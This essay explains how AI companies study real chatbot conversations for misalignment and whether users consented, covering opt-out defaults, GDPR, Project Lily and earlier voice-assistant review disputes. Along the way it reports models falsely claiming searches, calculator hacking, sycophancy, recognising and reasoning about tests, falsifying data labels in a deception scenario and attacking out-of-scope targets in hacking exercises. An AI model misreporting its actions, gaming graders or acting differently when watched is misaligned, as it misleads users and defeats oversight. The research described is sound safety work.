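# User consent when AI companies look for misaligned behaviour in real conversations

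## Why AI companies look for misbehaviour in real conversations

Companies that run AI chatbots, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), study people's conversations with their products. They do this partly to find misalignment, which is behaviour by a model (the trained program that writes the answers) that departs from what its developer intends and its users want. The conversations and tasks that real users have with a released model are called deployment traffic, though "production traffic" is the usual term in the companies' own papers. These users came for help with things like essays and spreadsheets, so studying their conversations raises questions about what they consented to and whether the company needed to ask them at all.

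Most misalignment in ordinary use is undramatic. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) lists the kinds that OpenAI counts. One is promising to work in the background. For example, a user asks for a long report and the assistant offers to deliver it in an hour, although it can't work after its message ends. Another is making false claims about tools, such as saying it looked up a train time when it ran no search. A model may also claim experiences in the world, for example by recommending a restaurant as if it had eaten there. Flattery is also a form of misalignment. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too eager to agree with people.

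### What tests before release miss

Developers test their models before release. A test, or evaluation, is a set of prompts with a method for scoring the answers. Staff write some prompts by hand, models generate others, and some come from difficult past conversations that staff selected. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give three reasons why the results can be a poor guide to the behaviour users will encounter.

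One reason to look at real conversations is that tests cover only what somebody thought to include, and people use chatbots for more things than any team can list. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while presenting the step as a search. OpenAI named this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model learns a trick that scores well without doing what the developers wanted. Nobody would think to test for this habit before seeing it. Such surprises may be infrequent, since Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new kind of misalignment in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

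Test prompts also differ from ordinary use by design. One of OpenAI's standard sets consists of conversations in which its existing models gave poor answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, warns that error rates on the set do not represent average traffic. A hard set is good for checking whether the company has fixed a known fault, but much worse for forecasting how a new model's behaviour will change in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which some kind of forbidden content had become at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. The hard set correctly predicted the direction of the change in 7 of the 13, about what chance would give. A random sample of ordinary past conversations, which the new model answered afresh, did so in 12, a large difference, though based on few cases.

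### Evaluation awareness

The third reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, which can change how it behaves. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, the developer learns very little from a good result about how the model behaves with the public.

Williams and colleagues measured this ability in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They first showed whole conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from real use or a test. In every group of tests, the copy classed 98.9 to 100 per cent of the conversations as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations. The cues were mostly crude, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it misclassified were largely from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments, which look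 rather like tests.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. To check whether GPT-5.2 does, the researchers used an AI judge, a model that labels behaviour by fixed instructions, to search its chain of thought (the working text that a model writes before its answer). The judge found explicit remarks about an alignment test in 26.8 per cent of samples from tests for scheming (covert deception of the developer), 1.2 per cent of samples from tests for reward hacking, and 0.018 per cent of real traffic. Metagaming, OpenAI's term for a broader category that covers any reasoning about grading or oversight, appeared in 62 per cent of the scheming samples, 76 per cent of the reward-hacking samples, and 0.12 per cent of real traffic.

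Newer models more often show awareness that they are being tested. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, put GPT-6 Astra through six scenarios designed to bring out deceit or sabotage. According to OpenAI, the model's reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 41.1 per cent of samples at a very high effort setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.5, and in 50.6 per cent at the maximum setting. In one scenario, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo said that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, because awareness of testing was so common and it had so little time to test.

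The trend continued in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz expects later models in the line to recognise every test unless OpenAI changes course. Anthropic has had the same problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often recognised tests and told its testers so (Nolan, 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’*).

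These rates probably understate awareness. Apollo's figures include only awareness that the model puts into words, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra writes shorter chains of thought than its predecessor, often without the evidence that a monitor would need. It is less clear how awareness affects behaviour. When the UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises, the model often attacked targets outside the permitted scope. It also often reasoned that the whole environment might be a simulation. If Astra attacks such targets only when it correctly believes they are fake, the exercises exaggerate the danger, so awareness can make a model look worse than it is as well as better. The institute had not determined whether this was the case when OpenAI published the card.

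Conversations with real users mostly lack the cues that reveal a test. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 answer past conversations again, a detector classified 5.12 per cent of the results as tests, almost the same share as in live traffic.

### How rare a fault a sample can reveal

Real conversations solve the problem of realism and bring in one of numbers. Suppose that a fault occurs in a share p of conversations and that a company picks n of them at random. The chance that any one of them is free of the fault is 1 − p, and the chance that all n are free of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The sample therefore contains at least one case with probability

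1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For 95 per cent certainty, (1 − p)ⁿ has to fall to 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, the company needs about 3/p conversations.

Sheahan and Carroll work with samples of 100,000. A fault that occurs at a rate of 3 in 100,000, or 0.003 per cent, has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in a sample of that size. A fault at 0.001 per cent would appear once on average, but there is a 37 per cent chance that it would not appear at all. Small test suites are far more likely to miss rare faults. Williams and colleagues found after GPT-5.4's release that calculator hacking occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 answers. A suite of 1,000 prompts would miss a fault of that frequency about seven times in ten, even if the prompts matched real use perfectly.

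If a fault occurs in 0.003 per cent of conversations, a service with a billion weekly users who each have one conversation a week will produce 30,000 faulty conversations every week. Many people have more than one conversation a week, which would raise the total. A fault just common enough to show up in 100,000 conversations may therefore reach tens of thousands of people before anyone at the company has seen an example.

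The method becomes less effective below that level. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives one case in 200,000 messages as the lower limit for its own experiments. On the same service, that rate would still produce 5,000 cases a week if each user sent one message. A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of a million, and a company would need about 30 million to be reasonably sure of seeing it. For severe faults this rare, OpenAI still relies on tests designed to provoke them, including red-teaming, in which people attack a model to make it fail.

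The formula also underestimates the sample needed, because it assumes that whoever checks the sample recognises every case. If a judge catches only half of them, the company needs twice as many conversations. One sighting also isn't enough to measure a rate, because a sample that holds three cases on average will sometimes hold one and sometimes six. Companies therefore tend towards very large samples, larger than people can read. At two minutes per conversation, one employee would need more than a year and a half of full working weeks to read 100,000, so companies hand much of the reading to models.

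### One conversation, four practices

A man might ask a chatbot whether his landlord can keep his deposit. He gives his name, his street and the sum, and mentions that he moved out because of a divorce. The assistant replies that it has checked the current rules for his city and that the landlord must pay, but it didn't run a search. Four things can happen to this conversation, and a company may do more than one of them.

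In transcript review, people or AI judges read a sample of past conversations, including his. Software may first remove his name and street, a step called de-identification. An AI judge told to look for false claims about tools compares the reply with the record of what the model did, finds no record of a search and flags the answer. An employee may then read the conversation to check the label, long after the man received his answer.

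In a replay, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, the company keeps the conversation up to the man's question, deletes the reply, and has an unreleased model write a new one. If the new reply also claims a search that never took place, the judge counts a fault against the model before the public has used it. The man never sees the new reply.

Aggregate analysis looks at groups of conversations. In Anthropic's tool for this, Anthropic Insights (called Clio until 2026), a model writes a short summary of each conversation, here perhaps "tenant asks about the return of a deposit". The software groups it with thousands of similar ones, and staff see a heading such as "disputes with landlords" and a count. They can learn, without reading about this man's divorce, that people often bring legal questions to the chatbot.

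The last practice, A/B testing, changes the answer he receives. A company can randomly assign users to two versions of a model, called variants, and compare the results. Suppose the man is assigned the newer variant. He might read that the model has not looked up the rules, or he might get even warmer assurance that he is in the right. He takes whichever answer he gets to his landlord. He may notice an unfamiliar tone, but a single conversation gives him nothing to compare it with.

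| Practice | Who or what sees the words | Does the user's own answer change? | Could the user notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript review | An AI judge, and sometimes employees | No | No |
| Replay with an unreleased model | The unreleased model and an AI judge | No; the new answer never reaches the user | No |
| Aggregate analysis | A model that writes summaries; employees see only groups and counts | No | No |
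| Variant | The variant that answers; employees compare results between groups | Yes | Sometimes, if the change is large, though rarely that it is part of a test |

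## What users have agreed to: informed consent, notice and default settings

The man with the deposit accepted the company's terms when he opened his account, and he may have clicked past a setting about training. Whether he consented to anyone reading, replaying or counting his conversation depends on what consent requires. The most detailed account of what it requires comes from medicine and research on human volunteers.

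### The elements of informed consent

The Belmont Report, which a US national commission issued in 1979, sets out ethical principles for research on people. Congress had created the commission after the public learned of the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades and hid the diagnosis from them. The commission divided informed consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Researchers should tell people the procedure, its purpose, the expected risks and benefits, and the alternatives, and offer them a chance to ask questions and to withdraw at any time. Even a capable person can fail to understand a hurried or badly organised explanation, so the commission wanted researchers to check that people had understood, and to check more carefully when the risks were greater. Voluntariness rules out threats and undue influence, such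 as an excessive reward.

Bioethicists usually add competence (the ability to make the decision) and the decision itself. A patient who understands a proposed operation but has said nothing about it has not yet authorised it. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguish two senses of consent. The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a person who understands the proposal deliberately gives permission, free from others' control. The second is whatever satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on a hospital form. A patient who signs the form without understanding it has consented only in the second sense.

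Clicking "accept" on terms of service gives a company a kind of institutional consent. The user has to act, but one click covers payment, copyright, disputes and data, and anyone who refuses can't use the service. Notice is a weaker standard still, because a company can notify someone who objects or who never reads the message. An opt-out setting gives real control to people who find it, but the company treats everyone who never opens the menu as willing, so the people who are likely to know least never actively agree.

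The Belmont commission allowed researchers to withhold some information if the study truly required it, the undisclosed risks were no more than minimal, and the researchers planned to debrief people where appropriate. A company comparing two variants might want this latitude, since users who know that one variant flatters more may react differently to it. The case for withholding information is weaker for old transcripts, because telling a user about the review can't change what they already wrote, though a general warning in advance might make people write more guardedly.

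### Defaults, human readers and retention

OpenAI and Google use consumers' text chats to improve their models unless the user refuses. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026) says that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations "unless you opt out". Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that users of the Gemini chatbot must turn off a setting named Keep activity to stop their future chats from being used for training and sent to the reviewers who help with it.

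Anthropic describes its setting for training on chats in more than one way. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to company policies, reproduces text from the Anthropic privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, under which the company may train on chats "unless you opt out through your account settings". In *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic says it uses chats for training if the user chooses to allow it. In a policy for people who don't use its products, it refers to users who have "opted into" training. These descriptions can't all be right if opt-in and opt-out have their ordinary meanings.

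In 2025, Anthropic began asking consumers for permission to train on their chats. It had previously left these chats out of training, apart from feedback and flagged conversations. According to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), new users would choose at sign-up. Existing users would see a pop-up and have until 8 October 2025 to decide, after which they would have to choose before they could keep using Claude. Anthropic would keep chats for five years if the user agreed, and for 30 days, as before, if not. The change applied only to new or resumed chats and did not cover business plans.

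A choice that every user must make is closer to consent than a setting three menus deep, but the design of Anthropic's pop-up weakened that consent. TechCrunch reported in August 2025 that the pop-up had a large "Accept" button, with a smaller training switch below it that was already on. A programmer who pressed the button to get back to work would also have agreed to five years of data retention. Anthropic showed every user an opt-out, which is better notice than most people get, but clicking "Accept" is poor evidence that a user decided to allow training.

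The companies differ more in how openly they disclose human reading. Google's main privacy notice tells users that human reviewers, some employed by outside contractors, look at some of the data, and asks people not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. OpenAI's help page on consumer data says authorised staff and contractors may access chats to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support or troubleshooting, handle legal matters, and improve models "unless you have opted out". The passage on disclosure in OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) is much vaguer. It mentions vendors that "access, process, or store" personal data, which could mean data centres that store chats or people who read them.

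Under Project Lily, OpenAI pays contractors to rate real ChatGPT conversations. The reporters who revealed the project asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their conversations. OpenAI didn't answer, but pointed to a help page after the story came out, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026).

Anthropic's help articles give different accounts of when employees can read a user's chats with Claude. An article on how Anthropic protects personal data says that employees cannot access conversations by default, with exceptions for feedback and for enforcing its usage policy. *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* adds that when users allow training, a small number of staff involved in training can access their conversations, after software has removed the link to the user's account. According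 to Constantin, Anthropic also confirmed to reporters that people review chats from users who allow training. Someone who read only the first article could reasonably conclude that no employee would see an ordinary chat.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may all still have people read a user's conversations after the user opts out of training. OpenAI can open chats for the other purposes on its list, including "to troubleshoot issues affecting the product experience". On a loose reading, that phrase covers much misalignment research, since a model falsely claiming to have searched the web is an issue with the product. Google still uses human reviewers to protect itself, its users and the public. If Anthropic's safety software flags a conversation, the company can use it to detect harmful content, enforce its policies or advance safety research.

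These exceptions make sense for abuse, because a person planning a fraud shouldn't be able to switch off fraud detection. They fit misalignment less well, since the fault is in the model and the user has done nothing to justify taking away their choice.

All three companies may also use a conversation that a user rates or reports, even if the user has refused training. Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, and Google collects the user's comment along with up to the last 24 hours of their chats. A thumbs-down looks like a comment on one bad answer, and people have most reason to press it when the model has just misbehaved. By reporting the invented search, the man who had refused training would also have given the company the name, the street and the details of the divorce.

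Companies may keep a chat longer once they have de-identified, flagged or reviewed it. OpenAI removes a deleted chat within 30 days, unless it has de-identified the chat and separated it from the account, or must keep it for security or legal reasons. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* also gives 30 days for deleted chats, but up to five years for de-identified copies in training pipelines. Anthropic keeps chats flagged as breaking its usage policy for two years, and the scores from the flagging software for up to seven. Google deletes saved activity after 18 months by default, but it keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them, because they are no longer connected to the account.

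Each company has a more private mode for single conversations. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats but may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety. Google keeps its temporary chats for 72 hours, and Anthropic does not use incognito chats for model improvement, whatever the user's main setting. These modes suit someone who knows in advance that a conversation will be sensitive. They are less useful to someone like the man with the deposit, who began with a question about tenancy law and only mentioned the divorce later.

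Business customers start from the opposite default. OpenAI doesn't train on content from its business, education and developer products unless the organisation chooses to share it, and Anthropic excluded its commercial services from the 2025 change. Under Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, an organisation can also receive an audit record of when Anthropic staff viewed its content. These arrangements show that opt-in sharing and access records are both technically possible.

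| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on consumer text chats | On unless the user opts out | A choice at sign-up; the policy describes an opt-out | On while Keep activity is on |
| Where users learn of human reading | Help page | Help articles, which differ | Main privacy notice and help page |
| Human access after refusal | Abuse, security, support, troubleshooting, legal matters | Flagged chats and feedback | Safety and protection; feedback |
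| How long chats last | Until deletion, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Up to 30 days after deletion; up to 5 years in training data; 2 years if flagged | 18 months by default; up to 3 years once reviewed |
| Temporary or incognito chats | No training; up to 30 days | Not used to improve Claude | No training; 72 hours |
| Business accounts | No training by default | Separate commercial terms | Separate terms may apply |
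| Does refusing training stop aggregate analysis? | The company does not offer this | The company does not offer this | No |
| Does it keep the user out of A/B tests? | The company does not offer this | The company does not offer this | The company does not offer this |

### What the training setting leaves out

The last two rows matter most for misalignment research, because much of that research isn't training. Google says explicitly that Gemini settings do not control the processing of chats to create anonymised data for improving its services. OpenAI tells users that it aggregates or de-identifies personal data to analyse how people use its services and to do research, but its opt-out covers only training. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes safeguards such as minimum group sizes, but no way for users to decline. Anthropic also runs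 a separate version of Clio for safety work, and authorised staff can trace its results to individual accounts.

A user could therefore turn off training at all three companies and still have a model summarise their chats for a research report. Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups each study roughly 250,000 conversations through such summaries. Its announcement details privacy protection and independent auditing but does not discuss whether the people in the conversations had agreed or could have refused.

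Notice of this kind of research has improved somewhat. The July 2026 text that ConductAtlas reproduces adds "broader research on AI-related topics such as the societal impacts of AI" to Anthropic's stated purposes, and mentions the publication of aggregate findings. But most users will have seen at most the short version, Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026), which summarises the July changes under headings such as connected apps, age checks and voluntary studies, and leaves out the new research purpose. It correctly states that users control whether Anthropic uses their conversations to improve its models, but a reader could easily take this to mean control over research in general.

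The training setting has even less to do with A/B tests, because it governs what happens to a conversation afterwards, not which variant the user gets. Google mentions measuring performance and learning how to route requests to new models, and OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) mentions analytics, measurement and research. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic don't present the setting as a way to stay out of comparisons between variants. As they describe it, the man could opt out and still get the more flattering variant the next day.

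### What European law requires

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must express it through a statement or a clear affirmative act. The regulation's preamble rules out silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes, so leaving on a training setting that is on by default would not count as consent.

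Consent is one of six legal bases for using personal data, and the companies mostly avoid the consent test by relying on another, legitimate interests. This basis lets a company process data when it needs to for a lawful purpose of its own or of others, provided that the person's interests and rights do not outweigh that purpose. OpenAI cites legitimate interests for improving its services and for research. Anthropic cites them in the July text for research other than training. Google cites them for developing its products and machine-learning technology.

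Google asks for consent before it uses audio, video and screen recordings from Gemini Live, its voice mode, to improve its services. In an earlier version of the notice, from August 2026, Google explains that written transcripts of the same sessions fall under the Keep activity setting. If a woman describes her illness aloud, Google needs her permission to use the recording for this purpose, but it can use the transcript unless she has turned Keep activity off. A voice can identify a person in ways that text can't, which may explain the difference, but the distinction is odd for someone worried about strangers reading what she said.

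A company that relies on legitimate interests must tell people it is doing so and let them object. If a person objects, the company must stop processing their data unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests. This right is broader than the training switch because, in principle, it also covers research and aggregate analysis. OpenAI lists the right for users in Europe but not in its US policy. In practice the right is hard to use, because a person has to know that the analysis exists, find the form and possibly argue their case.

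The leading decision on the duty to inform people is EDPS v SRB, which the Court of Justice of the European Union gave in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and passed comments to the consultancy Deloitte without having told the writers that it would do so. The board argued that Deloitte couldn't identify the writers. The court held that the duty to inform applies when an organisation collects the data, and that it depends on whether that organisation can identify the people concerned, not on whether the recipient can.

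Constantin applies the ruling to chatbots and concludes that OpenAI owed users the information when it collected their conversations, whether or not a contractor could later tell who wrote them. That seems right. De-identifying conversations before review protects people, but it doesn't excuse a company from mentioning the review. The ruling has limits, though. It concerned a sister law with very similar wording that binds EU institutions, and it required notice, not consent. The court also accepted that coded data may not count as personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone, which could ease the rules for contractors. It did not have to decide whether a sentence in a help centre is prominent enough to count as notice.

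Italy's data protection authority was stricter with OpenAI. In December 2024 it fined the company €15 million, including €9 million for processing data without an adequate legal basis, and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign on Italian television and radio. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal, so the decision shows how one regulator read the law but is weak evidence of what the courts require of chatbot companies in general.

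### People in other people's chats

The man's conversation also concerns a landlord and a former wife, and neither of them had a setting to change. Any chat about a quarrel, a diagnosis in the family or a difficult colleague contains information about someone who may never have used the service. Even a well-informed user can't consent on that person's behalf.

When users describe other people in conversations, companies mainly make the users responsible for having permission and give the people described some rights over the data. Anthropic's July 2026 text makes users responsible for having the necessary permission to provide what they enter. Hardly anyone asks a former spouse before seeking advice about a divorce, and a rule that required it would stop people from getting help. Anthropic's policy for non-users lists rights to see, correct and delete data and to object to its use, depending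 on where the person lives. Anthropic warns that these rights are limited and that requests about training data are complex to carry out. To use these rights, the former spouse would also need to suspect that the conversation existed.

The GDPR requires companies to inform people whose data they obtained from someone else, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The exception fits here, and applying the rule strictly could do harm. To notify the former wife, a company would have to work out who she is from her former husband's account and then write to her about it.

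People have always discussed their relatives with friends, doctors and lawyers without asking, so this arguably changes little, and a chatbot's answer to the man does his former wife no obvious wrong. But friends don't usually keep a transcript for three years or pass it to a contractor. Separating the chat from his account removes his email address but leaves the story, and a street name and a few details might be enough for a neighbour to recognise her. Anthropic also tries to filter or obscure sensitive data, which matters more for people like her than any setting because they have no way to consent.

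### What users know

Most users don't seem to know about even the best-publicised practice, training on their chats. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Kathrin Grosse and Nico Ebert, 2025) reports a survey of a representative sample of 3,270 UK adults, about a third of whom used a chatbot at least once a week. The majority were unaware that companies could train on their data and that they could opt out. The survey dates from 2024, before Anthropic's pop-up and the reports about contractors, so awareness may have risen since. Still, training on chats is simpler to explain than replaying a conversation with an unreleased model, so people are unlikely to understand the replay better.

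Users also bring expectations from other settings. Jabari Kwesi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 Americans who had used general chatbots for their mental health, and found that participants mistakenly believed the rules protecting what patients tell licensed therapists also covered these conversations. The study is too small to show how common this belief is, but it does show that people may disclose a lot because they expect a protection that doesn't exist. A line about "service providers" in a privacy notice won't correct that belief.

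Even users who read privacy policies carefully may not learn what companies do with their chats. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, Jennifer King and colleagues (2025) examined the privacy documents of six large US developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and the documents often lacked essential information about the companies' practices. Few people read such documents at all. When Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network, three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98 per cent missed a clause in the terms that required them to hand over their first-born child as payment.

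Understanding is the weakest element of consent. Disclosure is patchy, but a persistent reader can find most of what the companies do with ordinary chats. Consent is fairly voluntary, because nobody has to use a chatbot and users can usually refuse training without losing much. Google is a partial exception. Under the August 2026 version of its notice, turning off Keep activity also disconnected Gemini from some apps, including Google Workspace, so users who refused could no longer use it to search their email.

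Users can withdraw consent only for the future. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says that once a user turns training off, the company will stop using stored chats in future training, but the chats will remain in training that has already begun and in finished models. OpenAI promises only to keep new conversations out of training. Keeping earlier data is not wrong in itself, and medical trials often do it when a volunteer leaves, but those volunteers, unlike these users, are told about it before they join.

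### Whether a working setting is enough

Companies can reasonably reply that adults make most of their choices about products without studying them, and that treating every such choice as void would be paternalistic. A clear, working switch that people can use without penalty lets those who mind keep their chats out, and saves everyone else from filling in another form. If the data then helps a company detect a model's deceptive claims about its searches, all the model's users benefit. On this view, a setting respects people's choices better than a consent procedure that most would click through.

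Default settings strongly influence what people choose. In the best-known experiment on this, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein (2003) asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42 per cent agreed; when they were donors by default and had to opt out, 82 per cent remained donors. The two groups presumably had much the same values, so the default determined the answer for a large share of them. A company that cites the millions of users who left training on as evidence of consent can't tell which of them were willing and which never looked at the setting.

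One result from the same experiment favours the companies. When Johnson and Goldstein had a further group choose with no default, 79 per cent agreed to donate, almost as many as under opt-out. A default can therefore match what most people would choose if asked plainly. But many people admire organ donation, and helping an AI company may be less popular, so the figure doesn't necessarily apply to chat data.

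In 2025, Anthropic required every consumer user to choose whether it could train its models on their chats. The switch was on by default, so the people who left it on include both those who agreed and those who were in a hurry. If the switch had started in neither position, Anthropic would have learned what a very large number of users wanted.

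## Reading and replaying users' past conversations

Users can't tell when a company reads their old conversations or replays them with a new model, because nothing changes for them. They learn about these practices only if someone tells them. Most of the detail about human review of conversations at OpenAI came from a leak.

### Project Lily

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors for Project Lily to read large numbers of ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and to rate and criticise the replies. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) drew on leaked internal documents and real user prompts.

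Much of this work is a search for misalignment. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which relays more of the 404 Media story, reviewers check whether the model answered the question and look for condescension, emojis, stock AI phrasing and sycophancy. They also look for replies in which the model poses as a person. The model can say that it found some information, but it shouldn't say "as a chef, I like to...". Sycophancy is the most serious of these problems. Cox cites several lawsuits that partly blame GPT-4o's flattery for users' suicides.

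The reviewers do not check facts beyond obvious mistakes, and other teams look for threats of violence or self-harm. One reviewer called the job, which paid more than $50 an hour, "very rote" and said that the instructions kept changing and often contradicted each other. OpenAI justifies reading people's chats by what it learns from them, and contradictory instructions weaken that justification because ratings made under different rules are hard to compare.

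Reviewers don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's "memories", the facts that ChatGPT has stored from earlier chats. Constantin reports that this summary appears above the prompt and can show what the person has used the chatbot for and where they may live. A user who knew about human review would probably imagine a stranger reading one conversation. But if the man with the deposit asked about a pasta recipe, the contractor rating his question might also learn from the summary that he is divorced and in dispute with a landlord.

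OpenAI uses a model called Privacy Filter to try to remove personal information before the reviewers see a chat. The model goes through a text in one pass and marks anything that belongs to one of eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Software then replaces each marked passage with a tag. OpenAI said in its announcement of the public version that the filter finds 98 per cent of the personal details in a standard benchmark. OpenAI itself uses a version adapted to its own data, which may do better or worse on real chats.

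If the filter misses 2 per cent of personal details and its misses are independent, a long chat containing ten such details has about an 18 per cent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of at least one getting through. The misses probably cluster, because OpenAI warns that the filter can overlook uncommon identifiers and is less reliable on short texts with little context. The risk may therefore be lower than this for an ordinary chat and higher for a chat from someone with an unusual name or situation.

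Even a perfect filter would leave in much of what users say about their lives. None of its eight categories covers a divorce, an illness or an affair, and the "secret" category is for passwords, not for things people confide. Removing these personal details would also defeat the purpose of the review, because a reviewer can't judge whether a reply was condescending without knowing what the user was upset about. OpenAI says the filter is not an anonymisation tool, and it acknowledged to 404 Media that sensitive details can reach reviewers.

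OpenAI's help page on consumer data already disclosed human reading of conversations in June 2026, before the leak. On the current page, OpenAI also asks users not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed, and says it logs all access. But a user deciding about the training setting would more naturally read OpenAI's page on model improvement, and the June copy of that page discussed training without mentioning human readers. Scattered disclosure is normal in the industry. King and colleagues found that all six developers they studied relied on multiple documents beyond their main privacy policies.

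OpenAI therefore gave notice, but in a place where few people would find it. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations. Two ChatGPT users have since filed a proposed class action, alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy and let outside companies review millions of chats without consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). OpenAI will presumably cite the help page in its defence.

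### The voice-assistant disputes of 2019

Technology companies had faced almost the same dispute seven years earlier. In April 2019, Bloomberg reported that thousands of people around the world listened to recordings from Amazon's Alexa and transcribed them. In July, the Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained more than a thousand Google Assistant recordings from a contractor. Devices had made about 150 of them when nobody had given the wake command. Later that month, the Guardian reported that contractors who graded Apple's Siri regularly heard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex. All three companies had told users that they used recordings to improve their services, but none had made clear that people would listen.

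Apple changed the most. It suspended the grading within about a week, apologised in August, and then stopped keeping Siri recordings by default. Users could opt in to sharing their recordings, and only Apple employees would listen to them and delete any that Siri had made by accident. Google paused its reviews and later asked users to confirm their choice before it included their audio again. Amazon kept human review on by default but added a way to opt out. Apple later agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit over accidental Siri recordings, without admitting wrongdoing.

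The worst of the 2019 cases involved people who didn't know a device was recording. ChatGPT users choose to type their messages, so they have less cause for complaint about that, but their chats are more revealing in other ways. A Siri request lasts a few seconds, while a chatbot conversation can run to many pages and can come with a summary of months of earlier ones. Apple also limited its concession to audio and kept using computer-generated transcripts of Siri requests by default, so people worried about what they had said, rather than the sound of their voice, gained less from the change than the headlines suggested.

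Apple's choice is still awkward for OpenAI, because human reading needs far fewer conversations than machine reading does. If 500 contractors each read 100 conversations a day, they would read 250,000 in a working week. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 900 million users opted in and each had one conversation a week, OpenAI would have 900,000 a week to choose from. Volunteers might differ from other users, but condescension and emojis are common enough faults that the volunteers' conversations would still be informative.

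### AI judges that look for worsening moods

Models now do most of the reading of users' conversations at OpenAI. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to use models to find faults that nobody has thought to look for. The method relies on people reacting when a chatbot disappoints them, even if they don't know what went wrong. They may repeat a question, become curt or sound more discouraged.

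OpenAI uses AI judges to search past conversations for ones in which the user's mood got worse. The conversations come from users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their chats to improve models. The judge assesses whether ChatGPT did anything that might have caused the change, explains any fault, quotes evidence from the conversation and rates the severity from 0 to 7. Models then group the results into themes. OpenAI runs this analysis across millions of conversations in many languages.

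Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Sheahan doesn't give the underlying rates, which matter for privacy. If 1 per cent of other conversations broke a rule, 2 per cent of these would, and the judges would examine 98 unhappy people's chats for every two that contained a fault. The ratio also doesn't show that the model caused the unhappiness. A person writing about a divorce may get sadder whatever the reply, and a judge that has just detected the sadness may be more likely to find fault with the reply.

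The individual cases are a stronger argument for the method. One user had felt an earthquake and asked where its centre was. ChatGPT described a different earthquake and, when the user questioned this, insisted there was no evidence of a recent one in the area. Another user asked for an Excel macro to delete some data, but the request could have meant either certain cells or entire rows. ChatGPT assumed it meant rows and didn't suggest a backup, and the user lost all of their data. A tester who saw only the request and the code might have found nothing wrong, because the evidence was in the user's next message, which only a real conversation can provide.

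The method is much less suited to finding flattery, because flattery usually improves the user's mood. If ChatGPT tells the man that he is certainly right about the deposit, he may leave the conversation pleased and discover the problem only when he talks to his landlord. Sheahan reports that judges found some faults that users seemed not to notice, but the search still began with conversations that had gotten worse. Project Lily's reviewers can catch a sycophantic answer that a search for unhappy users would miss.

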